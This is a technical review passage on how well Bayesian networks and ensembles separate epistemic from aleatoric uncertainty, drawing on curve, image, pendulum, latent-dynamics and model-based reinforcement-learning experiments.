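Depeweg and colleagues tested their split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty on two curves and a simulated river before using it to select new data. Their models were Bayesian neural networks with an extra random input, called a latent input, that can produce noise of almost any shape. The results show that a good split is possible and useful, but not that an ensemble achieves one.

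The first curve is $y = 7\sin x + 3\,|\cos(x/2)|\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise. The noise is strongest at $x = 0$ and vanishes at $x = \pm\pi$. The 750 training points lie in clusters around −4, 0 and 4, so data are plentiful in the noisy centre and scarce between the clusters. The epistemic estimate was high in the gaps and low wherever the points were dense, but total uncertainty did not reveal the gaps.

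On the second curve, each output is either $10\sin x$ or $10\cos x$ with equal probability, plus a little noise. The two branches cross near $x = 0.8$, and the aleatoric estimate correctly dipped there. The epistemic estimate rose towards the right, where data were scarce. Each member of a probabilistic ensemble predicts a distribution with a single peak, so it could not represent this curve.

The river, known as the wet-chicken problem, is a square with sides of length 5 and a waterfall at one end. A canoeist earns more reward closer to the waterfall but returns to the start after going over it. The current is strongest along one bank and the turbulence is strongest along the other. Near the waterfall, the canoeist's next position is either close by or back at the start. The training data were 7,500 transitions from random paddling. Data were scarcest in a corner far from the waterfall,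 yet the epistemic estimate peaked in a corner beside it. Depeweg and colleagues explain that the dynamics are harder to learn there, so the model needs more data. An epistemic estimate can therefore depend on how hard a region's dynamics are to learn as well as on how often the agent has visited it.

The active-learning experiments started from these same datasets. In each round, the method selected 5 of 50 random candidates and retrained the network from scratch. Selecting data by epistemic uncertainty beat selecting it by total uncertainty on two of the three problems. On the river, selection added only 750 transitions to the original 7,500, yet the probability density assigned to the test outcomes was about 1.8 times as high (geometric mean) with epistemic selection as with total. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped only when the noisy regions were not also the unfamiliar ones.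 It did not help on the two-branch curve, where total uncertainty also rose towards the right.

The quality of the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depended on $\alpha$, a setting in the researchers' approximation of the posterior. At $\alpha = 1$, the split resembled the one from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the gold standard for small networks. As $\alpha$ approached zero, with the same network and data, the method became variational Bayes, a very common approximation, and the epistemic part vanished.

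### Good predictions with a wrong split

Models with latent inputs can also fit the training data with the wrong weights, as Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2019) show with a single unit in *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*. Where its output is positive, the unit computes $W(x+z)$ from the known input $x$ and the latent input $z$. Suppose the true weight is 2. A unit with weight 4 produces the same outputs if each $z$ is replaced by $(z-x)/2$. On new data, however, the model draws new values of $z$ independently of $x$. The second unit's predictions then rise twice as steeply with $x$ as they should, and their noise variance is four times the true value.

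Bayesian inference can fail to reject the wrong unit because the prior favours small latent inputs. If $x$ has a mean square of 2 and $z$ a mean square of 1, the replacement values have a mean square of 0.75, so with enough data the posterior gives the wrong explanation more probability than the true one. Yacoby and colleagues prove this for one unit and for networks with one hidden layer, under fairly general conditions. Their proof concerns the most probable combination of weights and latent inputs, and they leave open whether predictions averaged over the exact posterior would also be wrong.

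In their experiments, networks trained with variational Bayes could reproduce the training data well and still split the uncertainty inaccurately, judged against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. To correct this, they start every latent input at zero, so that the weights must explain the data first, and then penalise any dependence between $x$ and $z$. On the synthetic Depeweg dataset, the mutual information between $x$ and $z$ fell from 0.43 to 0.03, and the test log-likelihood rose from −2.34 to −1.97. The resulting splits were close to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

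These experiments show that a model's accuracy on recorded data is weak evidence that it separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty correctly. They do not overturn the 2018 results, because Depeweg and colleagues had already found that variational Bayes separates the two poorly and had avoided it.

### How a bad fit comes to look like noise

Probabilistic ensembles have no latent inputs, so they avoid this particular ambiguity. Their members can still confuse noise with their own errors, and the Gaussian likelihood makes such confusion hard to correct. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trace the problem to the gradient of the loss with respect to the predicted mean:

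$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}$$

Suppose that early in training a network's errors are about 0.01 in one region and 0.3 in another, and that its predicted standard deviations have adjusted to match. Dividing each squared error by $\sigma^2$ then gives errors in the first region 900 times as much weight as errors in the second. Training therefore mostly improves the fit in the first region, where it is already good. In the second region, the high predicted variance reduces the weight of the errors, so they stay large and keep the predicted variance high.

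Seitzer and colleagues showed this on a simple curve, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. A network trained on the mean squared error reached the best possible fit within 100,000 updates. A network trained with the Gaussian likelihood still had not fitted part of the curve after 10 million. A flat line through one full wave has a root-mean-square error of 0.28, so a network stuck on such a line would estimate the noise at 28 times its true level. The failure persisted across random starts, optimisers and architectures. Separately trained ensemble members would probably fail the same way, and where they settled on the same poor fit, their disagreement would not reveal the error.

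The proposed remedy, the beta-weighted loss, multiplies each data point's loss by a power of its predicted variance:

$$L_\beta = \left\lfloor \sigma^{2\beta} \right\rfloor L$$

The brackets mean that training treats the factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower its loss by shrinking the factor. At $\beta = 0$ the loss is the ordinary likelihood loss. At $\beta = 1$ the mean receives the same gradient as under the squared error, while the network still learns a variance. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ratio of 900 in the example falls to 30.

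Networks trained with $\beta = 0.5$ fitted the sine curve. Seitzer and colleagues also checked that the weighting doesn't distort the noise estimate, using $y = x\sin x$ with noise that grows with $x$. Within the training range, the beta-weighted and ordinary losses gave almost identical noise estimates, and both were well calibrated. The ordinary loss can therefore work, but it is most likely to fail when some parts of a function are much harder to fit than others.

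Dynamics data often have this property, because an object moves smoothly until something touches it. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks to predict the motion of an object sliding along a line and of an object that a simulated robot arm picks up and places. The table gives the test results for the best configuration of each loss, where higher log-likelihood is better.

| Loss | Sliding: error | Sliding: log-likelihood | Pick and place: error | Pick and place: log-likelihood |
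|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood ($\beta = 0$) | 0.0192 | 7.97 | 0.00163 | 18.72 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 0.0064 | 9.28 | 0.00096 | 24.68 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.0074 | 6.58 | 0.00102 | 21.32 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0068 | none | 0.00103 | none |

On the sliding data, the model trained with the ordinary loss fitted the easy transitions very precisely but treated a fraction of the rest as noisy. Those were the most important transitions, where the physical interactions took place. A planner that avoids noise would therefore avoid touching the object it is supposed to move.

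Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which allow for uncertainty about the variance itself, gave higher likelihoods than the beta-weighted loss on both datasets, but larger errors. Seitzer and colleagues say the right choice depends on whether the hard-to-predict points are outliers or essential to the task, which the loss cannot determine.

### Whether the two estimates move independently

If the split works, adding noise should change only the aleatoric estimate, and adding data should reduce only the epistemic one. In *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022) checked whether the two estimates interact in an ensemble of five networks, again using $x\sin x$ with growing noise. The networks trained on 1,000 points between 0 and 10 and made predictions up to 15, where the noise's standard deviation is about 50% larger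 than at 10. The ensemble's aleatoric estimate stopped growing at the edge of the training data.

A single network did extrapolate the growing noise, but the ensemble consisted of copies of that same design, so the difference may be due to chance. The comparison was also made by eye on a single function. Changing the loss affected the estimates of both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Beyond the data, the ensemble members disagreed little under the ordinary likelihood and more under the beta-weighted loss with $\beta = 0.5$. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori still rated ensembles with the beta-weighted loss the best overall combination.

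Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, ran a much larger comparison on image classification. They applied the entropy split to twelve methods, including deep ensembles, and computed the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates, which is 1 if both rank the images identically. On ImageNet it was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, a smaller ten-class dataset, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An agent looking for unfamiliar images would have chosen nearly the same ones with either estimate.

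Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also under-represented in ImageNet. Mucsányi and colleagues put this part at no more than 0.45 and attribute the rest to the decomposition formulas. However, they calculated that limit from the models' own epistemic estimates, so it is not an independent measurement. Their outside measure of noise was how much human annotators disagreed about each image. Even with the best available score for each method, almost all the correlations with this measure fell between 0.37 and 0.46.

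de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, object to using correlation at all. If noise and ignorance occur in the same images, two accurate estimates must be correlated. It is also not enough that each estimate follows its own kind of uncertainty, since total uncertainty follows both without separating anything. They therefore change one kind at a time. In one experiment they train on between 1% and 100% of the data, which changes ignorance but not noise. In the other they randomly swap the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training examples, which changes noise but leaves the inputs as they were.

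Ensembles of ten networks did best in these tests, along with a Bayesian method called Flipout. With the entropy split, the ensemble's epistemic estimate followed the amount of data closely, with a correlation above 0.95, and changed little as the labels became noisier. The aleatoric estimate failed because it rose as the training set grew, even though the label noise stayed the same. Its correlation with the epistemic uncertainty set by the experimenters had a magnitude of about 0.6. If dynamics models behave in the same way, an agent will underestimate noise early in learning, when it has little data.

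De Jong and colleagues got worse results from a variance split applied to the networks' raw class scores. Label noise raised both estimates, and the correlation between noise and the epistemic estimate exceeded 0.725. This split uses the same formulas as a probabilistic ensemble of dynamics models. But it then converts the scores into class probabilities, which a dynamics model does not need to do, and this conversion may cause some of the failure.

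On ImageNet, the epistemic estimate of an ensemble trained from scratch passed both tests, but its aleatoric estimate again did not. These results are stronger evidence than the correlations because the experimenters controlled the cause of each change. They suggest that noise affects an ensemble's disagreement less than Mucsányi and colleagues concluded, but that the aleatoric estimate does depend on how much the networks have learned.

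### The noisy television

Many environments give little reward until the agent has found something valuable, so researchers add an intrinsic reward for visiting places the agent cannot yet predict. The simplest version rewards prediction error, which does not separate noise from ignorance. If the environment contains a television showing random images, the agent can never learn to predict them, so watching the screen remains rewarding forever. Burda and colleagues described this noisy-television problem in 2018. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent itself switches on with a remote control.

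Rewarding disagreement avoids the problem in principle. Suppose the screen shows 0 or 1 with equal probability. The best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 however long the agent watches. But if each ensemble member estimates the average from its own bootstrap sample of $n$ observations, the variance between members is about $0.25/n$, so the reward for watching shrinks as the agent collects data. After 100 observations it is about 0.0025, or 1% of the squared error.

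*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak et al., 2019) tested a disagreement reward on pairs of handwritten digits. One kind of first image always led to the same digit, while another led to a digit chosen at random. A good intrinsic reward should eventually be the same for both, since the model has nothing more to learn about either. The disagreement reward fell almost to zero for both, but the prediction-error reward stayed higher for the random transitions. In a simulated 3D environment with a television and a remote control, agents rewarded for disagreement explored better than those rewarded for prediction error. Disagreement within a Bayesian network worked less well than disagreement within an ensemble.

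The digit test gives some evidence that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty falls with more data, which theory does not guarantee. In *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022) require epistemic uncertainty to fall as an agent gathers more data from the same environment. They found neither a proof nor explicit experimental evidence that it does so in ensembles of value-predicting networks. If disagreement levels off above zero, the television will always attract the agent, though less than it does when the agent seeks prediction error.

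Exploration by disagreement uses only the members' means, so its success doesn't test the predicted variance. The 2021 paper *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* tests the opposite approach, in which a network predicts the noise and the agent receives less reward for errors where the predicted noise is high. On the digit task, the network predicted a high variance for most of the random image, which kept the reward small, whereas plain prediction error again favoured the random transitions. This method needs no ensemble, but it has the weakness that Seitzer and colleagues identified. If the network labels a difficult but learnable transition as noise, the agent gets little reward for going there to collect the data that would correct the mistake.

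*Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) trains agents to predict quantities far into the future, where randomness in the environment and in the agent's own policy adds noise. It calculates the exploration reward by multiplying the prediction error by the variance between ensemble members, so the reward disappears once the members agree, even if the error is still large. This is correct if the remaining error is noise, but if the members share a bias, the reward also omits the error caused by that bias.

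*Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses learning progress, which rewards an agent for improving its predictions instead of for making errors. Random images give no lasting reward because the predictions stop improving. Learning progress is closer to the definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can reduce, because it measures that reduction directly. However, an agent can observe progress only after collecting data, whereas disagreement gives it an estimate beforehand.

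### From curves and images to dynamics models

The classification benchmarks may exaggerate how much the two estimates interfere in a dynamics model. With ten classes, total entropy can't exceed $\log 10$, so when a model predicts the maximum aleatoric uncertainty, its epistemic estimate must be zero. De Jong and colleagues regard this as a major limitation of the entropy split. The variance of a robot's position has no upper limit, so its aleatoric and epistemic parts can grow together.

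In other respects the tests are easier than robot control. The curves have one input and one output, and even the river has only two state variables. Most tests check only a single prediction. Frauenknecht and colleagues' random walk covers many steps, but its dynamics are only a sum. None of the tests measures how errors in the noise estimate accumulate when a planner simulates many steps with a complicated robot.

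The experimenters also drew the noise independently for every data point. A model could therefore pass all these tests and still underestimate how much errors accumulate when the delivery robot's corridor stays wet all day.

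## Tests against known model error

To test whether ensemble disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, an experimenter has to know the model's error. This is easy to measure with a simulator, because the experimenter can run the same action from a chosen state in both the simulator and the model and compare the outcomes. A single action gives the one-step prediction error, and a sequence of actions gives the error that accumulates over a rollout.

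### A pendulum with known dynamics

In the MACURA paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues made this comparison for a pendulum, whose state consists of an angle and an angular velocity and can be plotted in two dimensions. They simulated the pendulum from its equations of motion and added a little random noise at every step. A fixed controller swung it up from near the bottom and back and forth past the top. All ten runs started from the same state and ended after 170 steps (1.7 seconds), while the pendulum was still swinging widely. The runs traced a spiral on the plot and left much of it empty, including the centre, which represents a pendulum at rest at the top.

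They trained a probabilistic ensemble on these 1,700 transitions and laid a grid over the map. At each grid point they took the action that the controller would choose and computed the members' disagreement, using the geometric Jensen-Shannon score. They also computed the true error, as an upper bound on the total variation distance between each member's prediction $p_b$ and the true distribution $p$, averaged over the members:

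$$d(s) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b} \sqrt{2}\; D_{\mathrm{H}}\!\left(p,\, p_b\right)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{H}}$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how little two distributions overlap and has a closed formula for normal distributions.

The error was low near the spiral and grew with distance from it. Disagreement followed the same pattern and was low in the same areas. A suitable threshold on disagreement selected a considerable part of the map while excluding the areas of high error.

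Part of this match is guaranteed, because when members disagree strongly, some of them must be wrong. The members were also usually right where they agreed, which is informative because it isn't guaranteed. However, Frauenknecht and colleagues compared the maps by eye, for one smooth system with two state variables, and did not report a correlation coefficient.

The pendulum maps show that disagreement can separate accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, but not whether it grows in proportion to the error. The noise in the angle has a standard deviation of only 0.001 radians. If a member predicts the right amount of noise but misses the angle by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, the distributions hardly overlap and $d$ is practically at its maximum, as it would be for a miss of half a turn.

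Results from larger simulated robots suggest that the scale of disagreement does not carry over between tasks. Frauenknecht and colleagues tuned a factor in MACURA's stopping threshold for each robot, choosing 0.3 for a two-legged walker, whose dynamics seemed hard for the ensemble to learn, and 30 for a one-legged hopper. They tuned for stable learning and high return rather than accuracy, so these values are only indirect evidence about error.

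A good match over most of the map can also hide the errors that matter most. Frauenknecht and colleagues report that rare bad predictions strongly influence learning, although they hardly change the average uncertainty of the simulated data. A policy that exploits the model will steer toward states where the ensemble members agree on a prediction that is wrong and yields high reward.

### The one-against-the-rest score

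The one-against-the-rest score from M2AC (Pan et al., 2020) did worse on the same pendulum with the same ensemble. Its map was much noisier than that of the geometric Jensen-Shannon score, and the score was low around zero angle and zero velocity, where the error was high. No threshold produced a region with a clear boundary, and the regions didn't match the area of low error.

Some of the noise comes from choosing the one member at random. In state B of the earlier example, the members predict positions of −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3 metres. For the same state and ensemble, the score is 1.6 if the middle member is drawn and 3.7 if one at either end is drawn. The score also responds weakly to large disagreement, because the merged prediction widens as the members move apart. If the positions in state B were ten times further apart, the geometric Jensen-Shannon score would rise a hundredfold, but the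 average one-against-the-rest score would rise only from 2.5 to 4.8.

Pan and colleagues use their score in M2AC only to rank simulated transitions, so it only has to rise with the error. They judged it by the agent's return, not by measured error, and it did better than two alternatives on a noisy simulated robot. The pendulum test comes from the developers of a competing method and uses a single ensemble, but it shows that whether disagreement reveals an error can depend on the choice of score.

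### Whether the predicted probabilities are right

Calibration is a stricter test because it checks the size of the uncertainty as well as its ranking. Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues (2019), in *Calibrated Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call a dynamics model calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. For a continuous state variable, let $F_{s,a}$ be the model's cumulative distribution function, which gives the predicted probability that the next value is at or below a given number. The model is calibrated if, for every probability $p$,

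$$P\!\left(s' \le F_{s,a}^{-1}(p)\right) = p$$

The probability on the left is an average over the states and actions in the data, so the test is easy to run on recorded transitions but also easy to pass. A model that always predicted the overall mix of outcomes, regardless of the delivery robot's surroundings, would be calibrated but useless for choosing a route. Malik and colleagues therefore also ask for sharpness, which means that predictions should be as definite as possible. They show that a proper scoring rule, such as the log-likelihood, separates into a calibration term and a sharpness term, and argue that calibration matters more for planning.

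Their method corrects a trained model without retraining it. After each round of data collection, the agent sets some transitions aside and checks how often the outcomes fall below each predicted percentile. If only 80% of the outcomes fall below the model's 90th percentile, a correction function $R$ maps 0.9 to 0.8. The corrected model uses $R(F_{s,a})$ in place of $F_{s,a}$, which raises its 90th percentile.

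Malik and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model with finitely many states and actions gives the correct value for a policy, averaged over the states that the policy visits in the long run. Even a model that ignores its inputs can meet this guarantee, so a correct average does not imply a correct ranking of actions. The model must also be calibrated on the states that the policy visits. Once the agent optimises its policy, it visits other states, and the earlier recalibration may no longer apply.

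Malik and colleagues' clearest published figures come from a simpler problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options and learns from the reward. The agent predicted rewards with a linear model and chose the option with the highest optimistic estimate. Recalibration made no difference on two artificial datasets where the linear assumption held. On four real datasets it raised the total reward, for example from 208 to 604 on census data, where a perfect agent would have earned 1,200. Recalibration thus helped when the model's assumptions were wrong, but it could not supply knowledge the model lacked. For dynamics models, they also report that a recalibrated agent matched the best earlier results on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with half as much data as PETS.

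### Calibration away from the data

Later agents have used an even simpler correction. The agent in *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) holds back 10% of its data after each episode and searches between 0.01 and 100 for the single factor that best calibrates the ensemble's predictions on that data. This method, known as temperature scaling, can correct an ensemble that is overconfident everywhere, but not one that is too cautious in the corridors and too confident in the unvisited room, because the same factor applies to both.

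The held-back data also come from places the agent has already been. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) tested methods on data increasingly unlike the training set, using image classifiers instead of dynamics models. Temperature scaling worked well on images like those in the training set, but its calibration error rose significantly as the images became less similar. Ensembles also became less well calibrated as the images changed, but they stayed better calibrated than the other methods under large changes. Five members gave most of the benefit. Single networks with twice as many filters showed no such gain, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from size alone.

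Evidence that ensembles of dynamics models are well calibrated is limited, given how widely they are used. *Conservative Bayesian Model-Based Value Expansion for Offline Policy Optimization* (2022) describes the uncertainty from its 20-member ensemble as well calibrated. Its supporting analysis shows how the method's rollout horizon depends on the quality of the ensemble, but does not measure how often outcomes fall within the predicted range. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), which uses an ensemble for safe learning, describes how to obtain a provably calibrated model as an open question, especially when the data change.

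A model that is calibrated for one step can also be badly overconfident over twenty. Suppose the robot's true average distance per command in the long hall is equally likely to be any of the five members' predictions. After one command, the robot lands within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean 66% of the time, as the model implies. If the rollout draws a new member at every step, the robot lands within that range only 18% of the time after 20 commands, because the rollout treats a lasting error as independent noise at each step.

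Calibration has to be measured separately for each horizon. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a reproduction of a dynamics model for robots, uses two measures at each horizon. The first is the share of outcomes within one predicted standard deviation, which should be about 68% for a normal distribution. The second is the ratio of the average error to the average predicted standard deviation, which should be about 0.8 if the model is calibrated and its predicted spread is constant. Such tests need many separate trajectories because the steps within one trajectory share the same lasting errors. The paper's held-out test used four trajectories of 400 steps, which contain much less information than 1,600 independent predictions.

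Even a perfect calibration result would not validate the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. States A and B have nearly the same total variance, but it comes almost entirely from noise in one and from disagreement among ensemble members in the other. An ensemble with the two labels swapped could produce the same predicted distributions and pass the same test.

### Models that predict from images

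A robot with a camera has to infer its position from images. Even a small colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, most of them irrelevant to the next action. A latent dynamics model compresses the images into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how it will change.

The best-known design is the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2019 and later used in their Dreamer agents. Its latent state has two parts. A recurrent network updates the first part, $h_t$, at every step and so keeps a memory of earlier images and actions. The second part, $z_t$, is random. While the agent acts, a representation model $q$ infers $z_t$ from the memory and the new image $o_t$. A transition model $p$ predicts $z_t$ from the memory alone, without the image. Two further networks reconstruct the image and predict the reward. Training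 maximises

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}_q\Big[\log p(o_t \mid z_t) + \log p(r_t \mid z_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)\,\big\|\,p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\big)\Big]$$

where the dependence on $h_t$ is left out for brevity. The first two terms reward latent states that preserve the image and the reward. The last term pulls the prediction made without the image towards the inference made with it. Once the two are close, the agent can leave out the images and simulate long rollouts with the transition model, and Dreamer trains its policy on these.

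An RSSM is a single model, so it has no set of predictions to compare. In 2020, Ramanan Sekar and colleagues added an ensemble to an RSSM in a method called Plan2Explore. Each ensemble member predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and action, and the agent explores where the predictions differ most. Other researchers have since used differences between latent predictions to make policies more robust and, in safety filters, to keep robots away from unfamiliar situations.

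Latent disagreement relies on the extra assumption that the latent state still matches the robot's real situation. If the members agree, they have probably learned how one latent state follows another in the training data, but their agreement cannot confirm that match without an image.

### The design of *Biased Dreams*

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, tested whether latent disagreement tracks the error of long rollouts. They describe this as, to their knowledge, the first systematic analysis of the question for RSSMs. The four simulated tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart and making a cheetah, a one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker move. For each task they trained agents with five random seeds, for a million steps each. They tested the original RSSM, in which $z_t$ follows a normal distribution, and a later version in which $z_t$ consists of 32 categorical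 variables with 32 possible values each.

Five networks trained alongside each model predicted the next latent state, and their disagreement was scored with the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in MACURA. Training the ensemble did not alter the RSSM.

To compare latent rollouts with the simulator, the researchers added a decoder that reads the robot's joint angles and other physical quantities, but not its horizontal position, from the latent state. The decoder had a negligible effect on how well the agents learned. The researchers then ran the actions from each 50-step rollout in the simulator and averaged the absolute differences between the predicted and actual body positions.

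Berger and colleagues compared two kinds of rollout. In the first, the model received a new image at every step and predicted only one step ahead. In the second, which resembles Dreamer's training, it received no images after the start. Both kinds began from ten familiar and ten unfamiliar states for every task and seed, with ten rollouts from each state. From a large sample of states from earlier rollouts, the researchers classed those with the lowest disagreement as familiar and those with the highest as unfamiliar. Because they selected the states this way, the high disagreement at unfamiliar starts is not a finding. They rely on earlier work for the claim that disagreement detects unfamiliar states.

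### Disagreement fell while the error grew

When the model received new images, its predictions from familiar starts stayed accurate. The error from unfamiliar starts was high at first, then fell as the images corrected the latent state. This checks the decoder, since a poor one would have produced large errors even with images.

Without images, the error grew from both kinds of start, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low throughout rollouts from familiar starts. It began high in rollouts from unfamiliar starts but quickly fell to the same low level, while the predicted body positions moved further from the real ones. Both versions of the RSSM behaved this way.

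The result for familiar starts is the less surprising of the two because the score covers one step at a time. It does not measure the build-up of small errors, which MACURA's cap on rollout length and Infoprop's running total are meant to limit. Replaying actions in a simulator without feedback will also make the two trajectories diverge when the model is imperfect, especially for a robot that can fall over.

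The fall in disagreement when rollouts start in unfamiliar states is more troubling, because it makes the later steps look safe when they are not. Suppose the delivery robot, now with a camera, simulates a drive through the unvisited room. After a few steps, the predicted latent states resemble those of a familiar corridor. All five ensemble members were trained on plenty of corridor data, so their predictions agree, even though the real robot would be up against a wall.

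The harm this does depends on how the agent uses the score. A rule that ends the rollout at the first uncertain step would stop these rollouts at the start, where disagreement is still high. A penalty on each step's reward would have little effect after the first few steps. Neither would help with a rollout that starts in a familiar state and drifts away from reality while disagreement stays low throughout.

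Berger and colleagues also compared the predicted rewards with the simulator's rewards for the same actions, using 1,000 random starting states for each seed. The predictions were accurate with images but systematically too high without them. Berger and colleagues suggest that the familiar latent states are often those of a well-trained agent, which earns high rewards, so the model predicts high rewards for a rollout that drifts towards them.

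This explanation fits the results, but two other effects could contribute. The agent learned its policy from rollouts of this kind, so ordinary model exploitation would also make the predicted rewards too high. The simulator also replayed the actions without letting the policy react to what happened there. A robot that stumbled in the simulator kept making the movements planned for one that had not, which makes the real reward lower than the policy would earn in normal use.

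### Rollouts that drift towards familiar states

To look for a cause, Berger and colleagues projected the latent states of their best run for each task onto two dimensions and drew arrows showing the average direction of movement. Rollouts from unfamiliar states joined the main streams of arrows, which represent common behaviour in the training data. They call this an attractor. They also drew this plot for a probabilistic ensemble that predicts the physical state of a similar running robot. Its rollouts from unfamiliar states became unstable, with high error and high disagreement, which made the failure visible, while the RSSM's rollouts still looked plausible.

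The researchers describe this analysis as qualitative and its results as observations, not definitive findings. A projection onto two dimensions can make trajectories appear to merge when they remain apart in the other 228 dimensions of the latent state. The models being compared also differ in their tasks and training methods. The fall in disagreement is stronger evidence for an attractor, since they measured it directly over many rollouts, but it does not identify the mechanism.

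Berger and colleagues suspect that the cause is how such models learn their latent states, and that better uncertainty estimates alone will not fix it. There is a good argument for the second claim. Once a rollout has reached a familiar latent state, the next latent state is easy to predict, so even a perfect one-step uncertainty estimate would be low. The error is in the link between the latent state and the world, which a score based only on the current latent state and action cannot detect. A score that also used earlier steps of the rollout might still help, because it could retain the high disagreement from an unfamiliar start. Berger and colleagues instead propose changing the model, for example by restructuring the latent space or improving the inference of latent states during training.

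In their 2026 overview, Frauenknecht and colleagues accept that latent models behave fundamentally differently from models of physical states and call the uncertainty of latent models underexplored. The overview shares two authors with *Biased Dreams*, so it is not independent confirmation. The experiments cover two versions of one architecture, the RSSM. Berger and colleagues mention alternatives, including transformer models and V-JEPA 2, a video model from 2025, but leave them to future work. If the attractor comes from the RSSM's training loss, models trained in other ways may not have it. A model that generates realistic video could still have a similar problem, because a scene can look familiar without being the one the robot's actions would produce.

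## Experiments in simulated control with continued data collection

Researchers also judge ensembles by the reward that agents earn with them, because an agent with better uncertainty estimates may not learn better. Most of these experiments use simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine. The agent repeatedly acts, adds the new transitions to its data and retrains its model. A "real" step is one taken in MuJoCo rather than in the learned model. Methods that need few real steps are the most promising for physical robots.

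### Planning with PETS

PETS has no trained policy and chooses its actions by search. The agent first acts at random for one trial and trains the ensemble on the resulting data. At each time step of the next trial, the planner searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of action sequences from a probability distribution, simulates each one with trajectory sampling, moves the distribution towards the highest-scoring sequences, and repeats this several times. The agent executes only the first planned action before planning again, as is usual in model predictive control. After each trial, it retrains the ensemble on all the data so far.

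Chua and colleagues tested the effect of the search method by letting the planner use MuJoCo as a perfect model of HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner. The cross-entropy method, with five rounds of 500 action sequences, earned significantly more reward than drawing 2,500 sequences at random. They used the cross-entropy method in all their other experiments, so the choice of search method does not explain the differences they found between types of model.

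The planner scores each action sequence by its average reward over the simulated trajectories. Noise and disagreement between ensemble members both spread the trajectories, and the average reward does not distinguish between them. Suppose the reward is minus the squared distance from a target one metre ahead. In states A and B of the earlier example, the members' average prediction is exactly one metre, so the expected reward is minus the total variance. This is −2.02 in state A, where nearly all the uncertainty is noise, and −2.04 in state B, where nearly all of it is disagreement, so the planner would rate the two almost equally. The ensemble can separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but PETS never uses them separately, and Chua and colleagues left exploration guided by epistemic uncertainty to future work.

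The experiments tested PETS on four tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, reaching with a seven-jointed arm, pushing an object with the same arm, and running with HalfCheetah. On each task, PETS matched the final performance of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used model-free method, in fewer than 100 trials. On HalfCheetah it needed 125 times less data than PPO and 8 times less than soft actor-critic (SAC), a more data-efficient model-free method. A Gaussian process did slightly better on the cart and pole, but took too much computation for the other tasks. The published learning curves plot the highest reward each run had reached so far, averaged over ten runs. These curves can never fall, so they do not show whether performance later dropped.

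These savings show the value of having a model. To find out what the uncertainty contributed, Chua and colleagues compared four types of model.

| Model | Predicts a variance | Has several members | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic ensemble | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Single probabilistic network | Yes | No | 2 |
| Ensemble of deterministic networks | No | Yes | 3 |
| Single deterministic network | No | No | 4 |

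The probabilistic ensemble performed best on every task except cart-pole, and the two middle-ranked models were close behind. A single network with a predicted variance ranked above an ensemble without one, although the simulated physics had no noise to estimate.

A test with different planning horizons suggests one way the spread of simulated trajectories helps. With a single deterministic prediction, performance on HalfCheetah was poor when the horizon was too long, because the planner relied on distant predictions that were wrong. With a probabilistic model, a long horizon did little harm, because the simulated trajectories drift apart until the average reward at distant steps hardly depends on the chosen actions. Those steps then have little influence on the plan, whether the drift comes from epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty.

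### Short rollouts from real states

Planning at every step is slow, and Chua and colleagues' first attempts to train a policy by passing gradients through the model did not work. MBPO (2019) follows Dyna in training a policy on simulated transitions, using SAC, and needs no gradients through the model.

Frauenknecht and colleagues write in their MACURA paper that MBPO starts short rollouts from stored real states and draws a new ensemble member at every step, as MACURA does. Because each rollout starts from a real state, the simulated data can cover much of the task before errors build up over many steps. In their runs of MBPO, simulated transitions made up 95% of the agent's training data. The rollouts lasted one step throughout training on the two-legged walker, and grew from 1 to 15 steps on the one-legged hopper and from 1 to 25 on the humanoid.

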